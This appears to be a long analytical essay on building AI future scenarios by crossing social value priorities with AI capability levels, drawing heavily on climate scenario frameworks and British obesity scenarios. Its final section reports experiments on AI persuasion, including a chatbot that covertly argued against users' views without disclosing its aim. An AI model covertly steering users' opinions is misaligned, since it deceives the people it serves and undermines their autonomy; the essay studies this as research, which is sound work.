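These writers supplied stories, but the researchers chose the topics and sorted the results. That is typical of the field. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 scenario studies and found only five in which participants owned the process. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), participants do a little more, reading scenarios about AI in the news and saying who should do what to prevent the harm.

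None of these studies compares whole societies with different priorities, but a technique from *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) could help. A language model writes a story about harm from AI in the American news media in 2029, then rewrites it as if certain laws were in force, such as one that makes publishers provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. A scenario team could ask for a rewrite in which the public has different priorities and everything else stays the same. The result would still depend on the model's assumptions about how such a public behaves, so people would need to check it.

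### An illustration with the same AI and three priorities

In this invented example, a country of 10 million people has AI systems that can tutor children, diagnose most illnesses and do most office work. It has enough computing power for 20 million hours of AI work a day and can't get more for ten years. The table gives one way the country might use this AI under each of three priorities.

| | Equity-first | Growth-first | Autonomy-first |
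|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Every resident gets two hours a day, which nobody may sell | The highest bidders in a daily auction | Every resident gets two hours a day to use, sell or ignore |
| Who owns the gains | A public fund, which pays everyone the same dividend | The companies that buy the hours, and their shareholders | Whoever uses or sells the hours |
| Which decisions people keep | Any that could cost someone a home, an income or their liberty | Those that people make better than AI, or that customers pay a person to make | Whichever ones each individual wants a person to make |

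The equity-first government bans the sale of computing hours because the poorest residents would be the first to sell. It has people, not machines, decide evictions, benefits and prison sentences because those who can't afford to appeal would suffer most from a machine's mistakes. This society wastes a lot of computing power, since many people leave their hours unused while a cancer laboratory waits for more computing time.

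The growth-first government holds an auction because whoever expects to earn the most from an hour will usually bid the most for it. If companies win 18 million hours, households get the remaining 2 million, an average of 12 minutes per person per day. The cancer laboratory gets its hours if investors expect the drug to sell, but a poor family that wants a tutor is usually outbid.

The autonomy-first government lets people decide for themselves, so hospitals and courts must keep enough staff for everyone who refuses AI. It also lets people sell their hours. If poorer residents sell theirs to pay the rent, companies may end up with nearly as many hours as in the growth-first country, which nobody intended. The two societies would then differ less in who uses AI than in who was paid for the hours and who can still insist on a human doctor.

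These outcomes depend on the rules as well as the priorities, and the same priority could lead to a different rule. For example, a growth-first government might provide free tutors because better-educated workers produce more. The British World Markets scenario had the same problem. A writer can reduce this problem by giving a reason for each step from priority to rule, so that readers can reject one step and keep the rest of the scenario.

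Danaher treats the three labels as "ideal types", the sociologist Max Weber's term for simplified models that help people describe real societies without matching any of them. This partly answers the possible objection that no real country cares only about equity, so the labels are caricatures. A real government would probably mix the types, for example by giving everyone one hour a day and auctioning the other 10 million hours.

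Mixing doesn't help when people who share a label disagree. Some supporters of equity want everyone to have the same opportunities, while others want more equal results and would give extra hours to children who are behind at school. They may also disagree about whether foreigners or future generations should get a share. Lundgren (2023) argues in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism* that the field should focus on disagreements and on comparing axiologies. A scenario team could do this by splitting a pathway wherever its supporters would choose different rules.

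A label also describes only the side that won. In the Dutch survey, 38% of respondents supported the most popular health perspective. If equity-first came to power with similar support, about 62% of the country would have preferred something else, and some of them would try to sell their hours illegally or vote the government out. Jedlička's mechanisms are most useful here, because they help a writer work out what the losing side does next.

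The three labels also leave out some of what the American chatbot writers cared about most. Many of them feared that people would stop talking to each other, or would lose skills and creativity by letting machines do too much. A country could share its AI equally, grow rich and respect every individual's choices, and still leave its people lonely and less skilled. A team using these three pathways would probably need a fourth, for a society that puts human contact and skill first.

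## The case for crossing value pathways with capability levels

After choosing its value pathways, a team still has to decide how capable each society's AI is. The invented country above had the same AI under all three priorities, so the example could not show how an equity-first society would change if its AI became far more powerful. A team could explore this by pairing every society with every level of AI capability. Climate researchers have paired societies with levels of warming since the early 2010s, and teams can learn from their experience.

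### How climate researchers pair societies with warming

In SRES, each storyline led to its own emissions and therefore to its own climate, so readers could not use the scenarios to study how a poor, divided world would cope with mild warming.

In the framework that replaced SRES, one group wrote the SSPs and another produced the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), as O'Neill, Carter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework*. The RCPs trace the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Each is named after its radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. RCP2.6 ends the century at about 2.6 watts per square metre and RCP8.5 at about 8.5.

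The SSPs and RCPs are both "incomplete by design", since the SSPs leave out the climate and the RCPs are not tied to any particular society. A researcher combines one of each and adds the policies that would bring that society to that level of forcing. Some of these policies are packaged as Shared Policy Assumptions, which specify, for example, how closely countries coordinate their emissions cuts.

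The pairing works because very different societies can produce about the same forcing. Researchers can therefore hold the warming fixed and change the society, or the reverse. In one study that O'Neill and colleagues cite, global exposure to a mix of water, energy and land risks roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and doubled again by 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, exposure was 8 to 32 times as high in SSP3, the world of rival regions, as in SSP1. Values explain only part of the gap between SSP3 and SSP1, since the two societies also differ in population and income.

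Some pairs proved infeasible. Several integrated assessment models could reach the forcing of RCP8.5 only in SSP5, where economies grow fast on fossil fuels. They could not get down to 1.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre in SSP3, where countries barely cooperate. These failures suggest that a world of rival regions would miss the Paris Agreement's temperature goals whatever climate policies countries tried.

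Feasibility can also change within a few years. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) describes the seven scenarios that climate modellers began to run this year. Their designers now consider the old combination of SSP5 and 8.5 watts per square metre implausible, because renewable energy has become cheap and many countries have adopted climate policies. The new "high" scenario reaches about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for the old one. Modellers had found that SSP3 and SSP5 could produce similar emissions, and they based the new scenario on SSP3, the society that would have more trouble coping.

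### What worked and what did not

O'Neill and colleagues judge that the framework largely meets researchers' immediate needs. They counted 715 studies from 2014 to 2019 that combined an SSP with an RCP, on subjects from crop yields to armed conflict. Many concluded that social development affects climate risk more than any other factor, in areas including health, food, water and buildings.

They also found several problems:

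- **Researchers used the grid unevenly.** The middle pathway, SSP2, accounted for 30% of uses and RCP8.5 for 29%. The most popular climate was therefore the one that experts later ruled out.
- **Many studies used infeasible pairs.** This does little harm if a researcher needs only a population figure or looks a few years ahead, but it weakens a study of a whole society in 2100.
- **Participants in workshops often found societies without climate policy or climate damage unrealistic.** The new scenarios start from current policies instead.
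- **Some futures were missing.** The review's examples include unexpectedly rapid progress in AI.

Only the last of these is a fault in the list of societies. The others arose from how people used the grid, and an AI team would probably run into them too.

### Bringing AI into the climate scenarios

Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and should be included in them. In *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, Rylander (2024) reports that Carlsen sees three ways the field might respond: researchers might give up on long-term social scenarios, assemble a new scenario for each study from a database of factors, or use AI to help write scenarios.

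In *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025) instead kept the five societies and worked out how digital each would become. They noticed that the original narratives mention digitalisation only once, in SSP5. They measured it with a United Nations index that combines internet infrastructure, education and online public services, and found that income per person, research spending and population size predicted the index in 62 countries from 2003 to 2020.

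Under these relationships, SSP5 would become the most digital society by 2050 and SSP3 the least. The share of people in the 62 countries living in places with relatively low digital development would range from 5% to 45% across the SSPs, with the highest share in SSP3. In SSP2, Sub-Saharan Africa would not pass North America's 2020 level until 2085, and that date may be too early because the region's data come from two of its richer countries.

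This method gives each society exactly one level of technology, so it can't produce both an SSP1 with weak AI and an SSP1 with strong AI. It also nearly removes values from the calculation, because the statistical model treats lasting differences between countries, such as trust and culture, as fixed. A change in what people want can therefore affect the result only through income, research spending or population.

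*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026) comes closer to a crossed design. Its framework has three parts: the growth of AI, climate policy and AI policy. The researchers consulted 17 experts from universities, technology companies and other organisations. In interviews they asked how AI might affect efforts to cut emissions, when, and what the best and worst cases for 2050 would look like. Twelve of the experts also took part in workshops and surveys. The process produced low, middle and high estimates for ten quantities, and the researchers combined the estimates into four storylines:

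| Assumption for 2040 | AI Flop | AI Race | Climate-misaligned AI | Climate-aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, as a share of all electricity used in 2024 | 3.2% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| Change in the cost of renewable energy | −1.7% | −40.2% | −1.7% | −40.2% |
| Change in the efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +5.2% | +55.3% | +11.0% | +5.2% |
| Change in demand for passenger transport | None | +80.7% | +80.7% | −16.3% |

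The researchers ran these assumptions through an integrated assessment model. Total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 ranged from 11% above a baseline without AI to 1.4% below it. On these estimates, AI could do much more harm to the climate than good by 2040, though the range depends on how the researchers grouped the experts' numbers. For example, no storyline combines cheap renewables with falling transport demand and heavy electricity use, although the researchers could have included one that did.

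The storylines also differ in policy more than in values. In Climate-aligned AI, renewable sources supply all of AI's electricity. Voters might demand this because they care about the climate, or companies might choose it because solar power is cheap. A government facing an energy shortage would react differently in each case.

Two other teams crossed AI with climate policy more systematically. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate. Their weaker AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and their stronger AI resembles a new industrial revolution. With little effort to cut emissions, the weaker AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 and the stronger adds 0.8°C. In *Digitalisation impacts on energy transitions and climate targets*, Wilson, Krey and colleagues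 crossed four kinds of digitalisation with two levels of climate ambition. Electricity supply in 2050 was roughly twice as large in their most harmful digital future as in their most helpful one.

Both grids contain only one society. Wilson and colleagues built every cell on SSP2, and Ye and colleagues left out income distribution, so an equity-first and a growth-first country with the same total output would look identical in their model. Fan and colleagues varied the society but not the technology within it. Wilson and colleagues point out that the current revision of the SSPs would be a good time to make digitalisation explicit.

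### Six futures from three priorities

A small grid could cross the equity-first, growth-first and autonomy-first pathways with two levels of AI capability, modest and very powerful. Suppose modest AI is about as good as the public models of late 2026. It can finish many office and software tasks that take a person a day, but it fails often enough that someone has to check the work. Very powerful AI does almost all mental work better than the best human experts, needs no supervision and costs little to run. The table gives one plausible future for each pair and a judgment on whether the pathway and the capability level fit together.

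| | Modest AI | Very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Equity-first** | Everyone gets the same amount of AI help with school and health. Ordinary taxes still pay for most redistribution. **Consistent** | AI earns most of the country's income, and a public fund pays everyone the same dividend. **Doubtful**, because whoever runs the fund has enormous power |
| **Growth-first** | Companies buy most of the computing time. Output rises, and people who are good at directing AI earn the most. **Consistent** | AI runs most companies and output soars. People without shares have little to sell. **Unstable**, because most voters may stop putting growth first |
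| **Autonomy-first** | People choose between AI and human professionals. The choice costs little, since the country still needs the professionals. **Consistent** | Everyone may use AI for any purpose or refuse it altogether. **Inconsistent**, because some uses would endanger everyone else |

The autonomy-first society with very powerful AI has the most serious problem. If anyone can ask an AI system to design a dangerous virus, the government has to restrict what people do with AI or accept that one person could end everybody else's freedom. Patients would still have the right to refuse AI and ask for a human doctor, but that doctor would be much worse than the machine, and few students would spend years training for the job. A writer could fix this scenario by banning only the most dangerous uses of AI, but would then need to explain who decides what counts as dangerous.

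Whether the equity-first future is consistent depends on what its supporters mean by equity. Equal dividends would satisfy those who care about income, but those who care about power would object that a few officials control the source of everyone's income. A national fund would also give nothing to other countries. Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, argue for treating AI as a global commons to avoid deepening inequality. An equity-first world would probably need something similar, which no single country could arrange alone.

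The growth-first future is coherent at the start, but voters who can no longer earn a living have a strong reason to demand a share of the output, which would move the country towards equity-first. The owners of AI might also find that they no longer need the voters' cooperation, and in either case the society would soon stop being growth-first.

All three societies are compatible with modest AI, but the right-hand column is still worth keeping. A planner may learn more from a society and capability level that conflict than from a pair that fits, as long as the writer explains where they conflict.

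These verdicts are much weaker than the ones in climate research, where several computer models failed to reach a level of forcing. Here they rest on a few sentences of argument that another writer might disagree with. Deleting a future on that basis would be a mistake, because people can live for a long time in societies that look inconsistent on paper.

The grid also leaves out whether each society could reach its assigned level, a question climate modellers had to face. Just as only SSP5 reached 8.5 watts per square metre, perhaps only a growth-first world would spend enough to develop very powerful AI soon. A single country could import that AI whatever its priorities, but if the pathway describes the whole world, the writer has to explain who paid for the computing power and why.

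### Why AI is harder to pair than warming

Climate researchers can summarise a mixture of gases in one number, and a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a rich country or a poor one. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed the seven new scenarios, rely on this in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*.

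AI has no such number. The OECD set uses nine scales to describe what AI can do, and Fan and colleagues found no single consistent way to measure even digitalisation. Electricity use is probably the most physical measure available, but in the emissions study AI uses the same amount of electricity in AI Flop, where it achieves very little, as in Climate-aligned AI, where it helps make renewable energy 40% cheaper. Two equally capable systems may also lead to very different societies if one company keeps the first to itself and anyone can download the second.

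Experts disagree about the direction of some of AI's effects. Unlike the effect of forcing on warming, the effect of AI on emissions could go either way. Ye and colleagues find that AI adds to emissions overall unless climate policy becomes stricter. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports an estimate that applying AI well in power, transport and food could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, which would outweigh the emissions from data centres.

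A scenario team can compare societies fairly without reducing AI capability to a single number. It can write two detailed descriptions of AI, covering its abilities, its cost and who controls it, and use each description unchanged in every society. A climate researcher with results for 2°C and 4°C of warming can make a reasonable guess about 3°C, but the scenario team can't do the same for an AI between its two descriptions because it has no way to average them.

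The second difference, which is harder to work around, is that climate scenarios leave out the damage that warming does to society. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for this because other researchers use the scenarios to estimate damage and would otherwise count it twice. They acknowledge that their scenarios are plausible only if we assume climate change has no impacts, and that this limitation matters most for the hottest futures. Researchers can accept the assumption partly because warming builds up over decades.

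With AI, the assumption could fail within a few years. In Ye and colleagues' model, income per person grows by 1.8% a year in 2100 without AI, a rate that doubles income every 39 years. With the stronger AI, it grows by 4.1% a year, which doubles income every 17 years. Pairing SSP1, the sustainability pathway, with the stronger AI would bring rapid growth to a society that is supposed to have stopped pursuing it. People might spend the extra income on health and nature, or they might start to care about money again. Fan and colleagues warn that digital technology is both a cause and a result of social change, and that a breakthrough to AGI could require an entirely new framework for the scenarios.

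This is a good reason to treat a value pathway as a starting point. A team could describe a society's priorities and its AI in the first year, work out what people would do over the next five years, and then revise both before continuing. The six futures would still be comparable at the start, and the growth-first country could turn into something else. The drawback is that if each of the six storylines splits in two every five years, the team has 48 after 15 years.

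### How many futures people will use

Climate researchers have found that a grid can contain more scenarios than they can simulate. Detailed climate simulations take so much computing power that Van Vuuren and colleagues could include only seven scenarios. According to Hausfather, four of the seven are based on SSP2 and none on SSP4, the society ruled by a small elite. The design still allows other researchers to combine the results with SSP4, but the easiest data to use will come from other societies, and experience suggests that most people will use that data.

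AI storylines don't require a supercomputer, but they take time to write and read. Combining four value pathways, three levels of AI capability and two answers to who controls AI already produces 24 futures. Officials in an afternoon workshop will discuss perhaps four of them, and without guidance they may well choose the ones in the middle.

A team can shrink the grid by dropping a society that closely resembles another. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) reports the distance between each pair of SSPs. SSP1 and SSP3 are furthest apart, at 5.6, and SSP2 and SSP4 are closest, at 2.2. A team that wanted four societies might therefore drop SSP4 and keep SSP2, the middle pathway. This would be a bad choice for AI scenarios, because SSP4 fits one of the futures people worry about most, in which a small elite owns the technology. The distances depend on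 which features the researcher compares, and features that mattered little in a climate study could matter a lot for AI.

It is safer to keep fewer priorities and cross them fully with the levels of AI. Two priorities and two levels make four futures, and all four are necessary because a choice can have a much larger effect at one level of AI than at the other. For example, Ye and colleagues estimate how much consumption people permanently lose because of the extra warming from AI. With the weaker AI, the best carbon tax reduces this loss from 1.59% to 0.28%. With the stronger AI, it reduces the loss from 23.24% to 0.99%. Estimating that last figure from the other three would give about 22% if the tax removed the same 1.31 points, or about 4% if it reduced the loss in the same proportion.

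The same gap could easily appear in a set of AI scenarios, although a carbon tax is a policy rather than a value and storylines don't produce figures like these. Suppose the set describes a growth-first country with both modest and very powerful AI, but an equity-first country with only modest AI. Readers would have to guess what the equity-first country would do with very powerful AI, and they would probably guess that it would do more of what it did with modest AI.

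## Whether values or technology make more difference to outcomes

None of the AI scenario sets described so far combines each social priority with each level of AI capability, so readers can't use them to find out whether priorities or capability matter more. SRES gives a partial answer for climate, because its modellers took one of their four societies and gave it three different energy systems.

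### One society with three energy systems

That society is A1, the fast-growing world in which poor regions catch up with rich ones. In the version called A1FI people rely heavily on fossil fuels, in A1T they rely mostly on other sources, and in A1B they use a balance of the two. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) gives figures for one illustrative scenario of each version and one for each of the other three storylines:

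| In 2100 | A1FI | A1B | A1T | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 15.1 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| World output (trillions of 1990 dollars) | 525 | 529 | 550 | 243 | 328 | 235 |
| Energy use (exajoules a year) | 2,073 | 2,226 | 2,021 | 1,717 | 514 | 1,357 |
| Zero-carbon share of energy | 31% | 65% | 85% | 28% | 52% | 49% |
| Carbon dioxide emitted since 1990 (billions of tonnes of carbon) | 2,189 | 1,499 | 1,068 | 1,862 | 983 | 1,164 |
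| Sulphur emissions (millions of tonnes a year) | 40 | 28 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 48 |
| Income per person, richer countries relative to developing ones | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The populations of the three A1 worlds differ by no more than 100 million, their total incomes differ by less than 5%, and they use similar amounts of energy. But by 2100, people in A1FI have emitted about twice as much carbon dioxide as people in A1T, a difference of 1,121 billion tonnes of carbon.

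The gap between storylines is smaller than the gap within A1. If the balanced version represents A1, total emissions range from 983 billion tonnes in B1 to 1,862 billion in A2, a difference of 879 billion. Nakićenović and colleagues sort all the scenarios into four classes by total emissions, from below 1,100 billion tonnes to above 1,800 billion, and each of the three A1 scenarios falls into a different class. For someone who cares only about the climate, knowing A1's energy system is more useful than knowing which of the four societies will emerge.

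Clean technology and modest demand can partly replace each other. A1T and B1 have similar emissions, even though people in A1T use almost four times as much energy as people in B1. In A1T, 85% of that energy is carbon-free, compared with only about half in B1, where people have moved to a service economy that needs far less material and energy.

The effect of B1's environmental priorities therefore depends on which scenario it is compared with. B1 emits 1,206 billion tonnes less than A1FI, a rich world running on coal and oil, but only 85 billion tonnes less than A1T, a rich world that has already stopped using them.

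### The answer changes with the yardstick

Energy technology has almost no effect on the gap between rich and poor countries. In 1990 the average income in developed countries and the former communist economies was 16.1 times the average in developing countries. By 2100 the ratio is 1.5 or 1.6 in all three A1 worlds, but 4.2 in A2. Output per person shows the same pattern. It is about $75,000 in A1B and $16,000 in A2, while the three A1 worlds are within $5,000 of each other.

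The choice of society can matter more than technology for environmental outcomes as well as economic ones. Sulphur, which causes acid rain and harms people's lungs, is an example. Annual sulphur emissions in 2100 differ by 20 million tonnes among the A1 worlds and by 35 million among the four storylines.

The income ratios also don't always match what a scenario's society values. B1 emphasises equity and global solutions, yet its ratio is 1.8, slightly worse than A1's. A1 is built on the assumption that fast growth spreads to poor regions, and this narrows the gap slightly more than B1's concern for fairness does. However, the ratio compares only two large groups of countries, so it leaves out inequality within a country, such as a few billionaires alongside a large underclass, which many people in B1 would presumably care about.

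### Why SRES is not a clean experiment

The income ratios are largely assumptions. The IPCC describes A1 and B1 as explorations of pathways that gradually close the income gap, so a low ratio in 2100 is part of their design. Similarly, A2 is unequal in the table because the writers decided it would be. The emissions totals come from models, but the modellers also chose how quickly clean energy would improve in each version of A1.

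The four storylines also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of values. A2 has more than twice as many people as A1 and slower technological progress, so its high emissions can't be due to its emphasis on self-reliance alone. A1 and B1 are a fairer comparison because they share a population projection, but B1 also has slower economic growth and cleaner technology. SRES gives the A1 society three different energy systems but never holds the energy system constant across all four societies. The IPCC warns that mixing parts of different scenarios would make them inconsistent, so users can't create the missing scenarios by, for instance, giving A2 the energy system of A1T.

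The IPCC chose A1 for the technology comparison to show how a small early lead for one kind of energy can become a very large one by 2100 in a fast-growing economy, where companies replace power stations and factories quickly. The same three energy systems might have produced a smaller spread in the slower economy of A2, but nobody can tell from the published scenarios how much smaller.

A more basic difficulty is that the size of each factor's effect depends on how widely the scenario writers vary it. The energy assumptions in SRES cover "virtually all the possible directions of change", from mostly coal to mostly carbon-free. The social assumptions cover a much narrower range, and adding a society that stopped growing would probably have widened the gap between storylines. Similarly, a team writing AI scenarios that compared weak AI with superintelligence, but only moderately egalitarian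 countries with moderately competitive ones, would almost certainly conclude that technology matters more.

The models also add uncertainty. Even when modelling teams used nearly the same population and income figures for the A1B scenario, their emissions totals ranged from 1,301 to 2,073 billion tonnes. That spread of 772 billion tonnes is almost as large as the gap between A2 and B1.

SRES is therefore good evidence that the same society can have very different emissions, but it does little to show that values matter less than technology. Values could partly explain the difference between A1FI and A1T, because the people who decide whether to fund solar research or open another coal mine may care about clean air. The IPCC judged that technology is at least as important a driver of emissions as population or economic development. It did not list values separately in that comparison, presumably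 because they affect emissions through all three.

### Weight-loss drugs as a test

Nobody can check a scenario for 2100 yet, but the British obesity scenarios of 2007 are old enough for a first check. Drug companies have since developed much better treatments for obesity, which makes the set a test of how well scenarios built partly on values hold up when a new technology arrives.

Chipperfield and colleagues made different forecasts for drugs in different scenarios. In Scenario One, where self-interested people plan ahead, they expected companies to develop treatments with "a modest effect for many". In Scenario Four, where self-interested people react late, drug companies give obesity high priority because the market is profitable. They produce effective medicines that patients must take for life, but only better-off people can afford them. The workshop participants still scored this scenario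 the worst of the four for obesity across the whole population. They evidently thought that a good drug would do little to reduce overall obesity if most people couldn't get it and nothing else improved.

The new drugs, such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, imitate gut hormones that reduce appetite. Doctors often call them GLP-1 drugs, after one of these hormones. According to Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026), 11% of American adults were taking them for weight loss in mid-2026, up from 3% in 2024. The share of adults with obesity fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026.

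The drugs could account for all of that fall, which amounts to 3.1% of adults. That would require a little over a quarter of current users to have lost enough weight to drop below the threshold for obesity, if nobody else's weight changed. This does not show that the drugs caused the fall. Gallup relies on the heights and weights people report, which tend to be flattering, but it has used the same method throughout, so its surveys can probably still detect a trend.

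Measured weights would be better evidence, but the published figures are too old. AllSides' *US child, teen obesity rates reach record high* (2026) reports that the latest national survey to measure people found obesity in 40.3% of adults. The survey ran from August 2021 to August 2023, before most current users started treatment. Food Fix's *Is obesity really dropping, as Kennedy claims?* uses the same survey as its standard and finds that the best available evidence does not support the US health secretary's claim of a 2.5% drop since President Trump returned to office.

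In England, by contrast, obesity rose from about 26% of adults in 2019 to 30% in 2025, according to a study of health records summarised in London Sport's *Rising levels of obesity in England*. Far fewer people were taking the drugs. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of use and interest in using glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists*, surveyed adults in Great Britain in early 2025 and found that 2.9% had used them for weight loss in the past year. Even if all of those users had recovered from obesity, the national rate would have been only about three percentage points lower.

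Timing probably explains part of the contrast between the two countries, since Britain had about as many users in early 2025 as the United States had in 2024. Obesity trends were also changing before the drugs became common. Newswav's *Experts reveal the good and bad news about Britain’s obesity rates* reports on a study of 200 countries and territories, which found that the rise in obesity had slowed in rich countries, first among schoolchildren and later among adults. In Britain, it levelled off for girls around 2000 and for boys by 2005, long before the new drugs could have had an effect. pharmaphorum's *Obesity is rising fastest in young adults in England* also describes the drugs' effect on the English figures as uncertain.

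We can't yet tell from these results which 2007 scenario came closest, because the scenarios run until 2050 and their scores are relative to the trend at the time. A rise in obesity therefore doesn't refute a negative score. But the American figures suggest that "modest" may prove too low for a country where one adult in nine already takes the drugs.

### Who gets the drug

Values are easier to see in the rules about access. Jackson and colleagues report that about 3.4 million people in England qualify for weight-loss drugs under official guidelines. To limit the cost, the National Health Service (NHS) planned to offer treatment to 220,000 of them between 2025 and 2028, or about one in fifteen. Anyone else who wants the drugs has to pay around £200 a month. In a British poll from December 2024, 22% of adults said they would use a weight-loss drug if the NHS prescribed it, but only 8% would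 if they had to buy it.

A government that put equal access first could buy the drug for more people sooner. One that put prevention first might spend the same money on school meals, and one that wanted low taxes might leave people to buy the drug themselves. Several times as many people could therefore take the same drug under one government as under another.

Britain does not closely resemble Scenario Four so far. Jackson and colleagues found similar use of the drugs across social groups, although interest was higher among disadvantaged people. Because obesity is more common among poorer people, the same rate of use reaches a smaller share of those who might benefit. The University of Cambridge's *Nearly a third of adults in England live with obesity* reports that the gap in obesity between disadvantaged groups and everyone else has widened since the pandemic, though too few people were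 taking the drugs for unequal access to explain much of the widening.

American pharmacies also sell cheaper, custom-mixed versions, which Scenario Four did not emphasise. These made up 18% of use in Gallup's survey, and 53% of people who had switched to them from a brand gave cost or insurance as the main reason. Companies competing for customers can widen access to a drug even if nobody involved is trying to make society more equal.

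In the 2007 set of scenarios, each society's priorities and habits determine which treatments exist. That is reasonable for a country that develops its own medicines, but people in Britain can buy a Danish or American drug whatever their own society values. The set doesn't include the comparison that would be most useful now, between two worlds with the same priorities and different drugs.

A team could fix this by assuming the same effective drug exists in all four scenarios. In Scenario Two, where people put the community first and plan ahead, the public health service refuses to fund expensive treatments. But it might buy this drug in bulk once the price fell, since Chipperfield and colleagues expected people there to value obesity treatment as a way to prevent diabetes and heart disease. In Scenario Four, insurers would sell it to whoever could pay. Average obesity might fall in both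 scenarios, but the gap between rich and poor would probably widen only in Scenario Four.

### Technology can change values

A team that writes scenarios about the same drug in different societies still has to assume that the drug doesn't change people's values. Swierstra and Keulartz (2014) reject that assumption in *Obesity in 2020*. They wrote three scenarios about how genomics, the study of all of a person's genes, might change the way people deal with obesity. They start from a "co-evolution thesis" that technology and society shape each other. Existing moral views influence how people use genomics, and its use then changes those views.

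They compare this to a river. The present is the riverbed, which directs the water, and the water gradually reshapes the bed. By "moralities" they mean practices and objects as well as what people say about right and wrong, so a clinic's referral rules or a set of bathroom scales would be part of the bed. Philosophers call this process techno-moral change.

A writer can't work out the moral effect of a drug from the drug alone, because the effect also depends on the society that uses it. In Scenario Three of the British obesity scenarios, a caring society reacts late, and doctors wait until people need treatment. The treatment makes obesity seem normal, so parents and officials make less effort to prevent it, and more children become obese. In Scenario Four, the rich can pay for treatment that makes them thin, so being overweight becomes a sign of poverty and wealthier people look down on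 it more than before.

The definition of death is a well-documented historical case. Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and their heart stopped a few minutes later. Ventilators, which spread in the 1950s, could keep the heart beating for days. In Cape Town in December 1967, Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, which gave surgeons a use for those hearts.

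The following year a committee at Harvard Medical School published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, which proposed that doctors should consider patients dead if their brains had permanently stopped functioning. The committee argued that patients who would never recover were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old definition could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs. Many countries later adopted some version of the proposal. Most people would once have considered removing a beating heart to be killing, but it became an accepted way to save a life.

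The same machines had a different effect in Japan. Juro Wada, a surgeon in Sapporo, transplanted a heart in 1968, and the patient died within three months. Critics questioned whether the donor had been dead, and prosecutors investigated Wada for murder but brought no charges. Japan did not pass a law allowing transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997, and surgeons there did not transplant another heart until 1999.

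Technology forced both countries to face a question that had hardly arisen before, but it didn't determine the answer. It is hard to say how much of Japan's thirty-year delay was due to values. Beliefs about the body and death played a part, but so did distrust of doctors after Wada's notorious operation. If his patient had lived and nobody had doubted the donor's death, Japan might have changed its law much sooner, even with the same values.

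### Whether values can be varied separately

Scenario writers can still use priorities as a starting point. They can test how much those priorities matter by writing each storyline twice, once with the priorities fixed and once with people free to change them.

Suppose a growth-first country and an equity-first country both get very powerful AI. In the frozen versions, where values stay fixed, the growth-first country keeps auctioning computing time and the equity-first country keeps sharing it out. The difference between their outcomes is the effect of values, given that technology. In the free versions, where values can change, voters in the growth-first country lose their jobs and demand a share of the output, and within ten years the two countries pay similar dividends. The difference between the growth-first country's frozen and free outcomes is the part of AI's effect that works through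 values.

The frozen versions are unrealistic, but climate modellers also learn from scenarios in which societies never respond to climate change. The bigger problem is deciding how much of the dividend in the free version to credit to AI and how much to values. Without powerful AI there would have been much less money to share, and without a change in priorities the AI's owners would have kept the money. Because both were necessary, a team can't sensibly say that AI caused 60% of the dividend and values caused 40%. It can say how the outcome would change if either one were removed, which is usually what a planner needs to know.

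This approach also requires a guess about how quickly people change their minds. The American obesity figures moved within a few years of a new treatment, while the Japanese law took three decades. The starting priorities hardly matter by 2050 if the writer assumes the faster pace, but they matter a great deal at the slower one.

### AI that tries to persuade people

Ventilators and drugs change values indirectly, by changing what people can do, but AI can also change values directly, by talking to people. If AI is persuasive enough, a society's priorities might depend on who controls the most persuasive system, and it would make little sense to treat values as a separate axis from technology.

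Two experiments from 2026 measured how persuasive AI is. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the more impressive result, because people who only tell a researcher that they have changed their minds give up nothing and may just be being polite.

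Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In an experiment with 3,160 participants, they gave people a chatbot that argued against the user's view whenever a certain economic policy came up, without revealing that this was its purpose. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive.

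The covert chatbot's small effect is evidence against a popular story in which a company slowly changes what a country thinks by building a slight bias into an assistant that everyone uses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may use assistants for decades and discuss hundreds of topics with them, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election. But a scenario writer who wants such a bias to change a whole society's priorities would need a reason to expect a much larger effect over a longer period.

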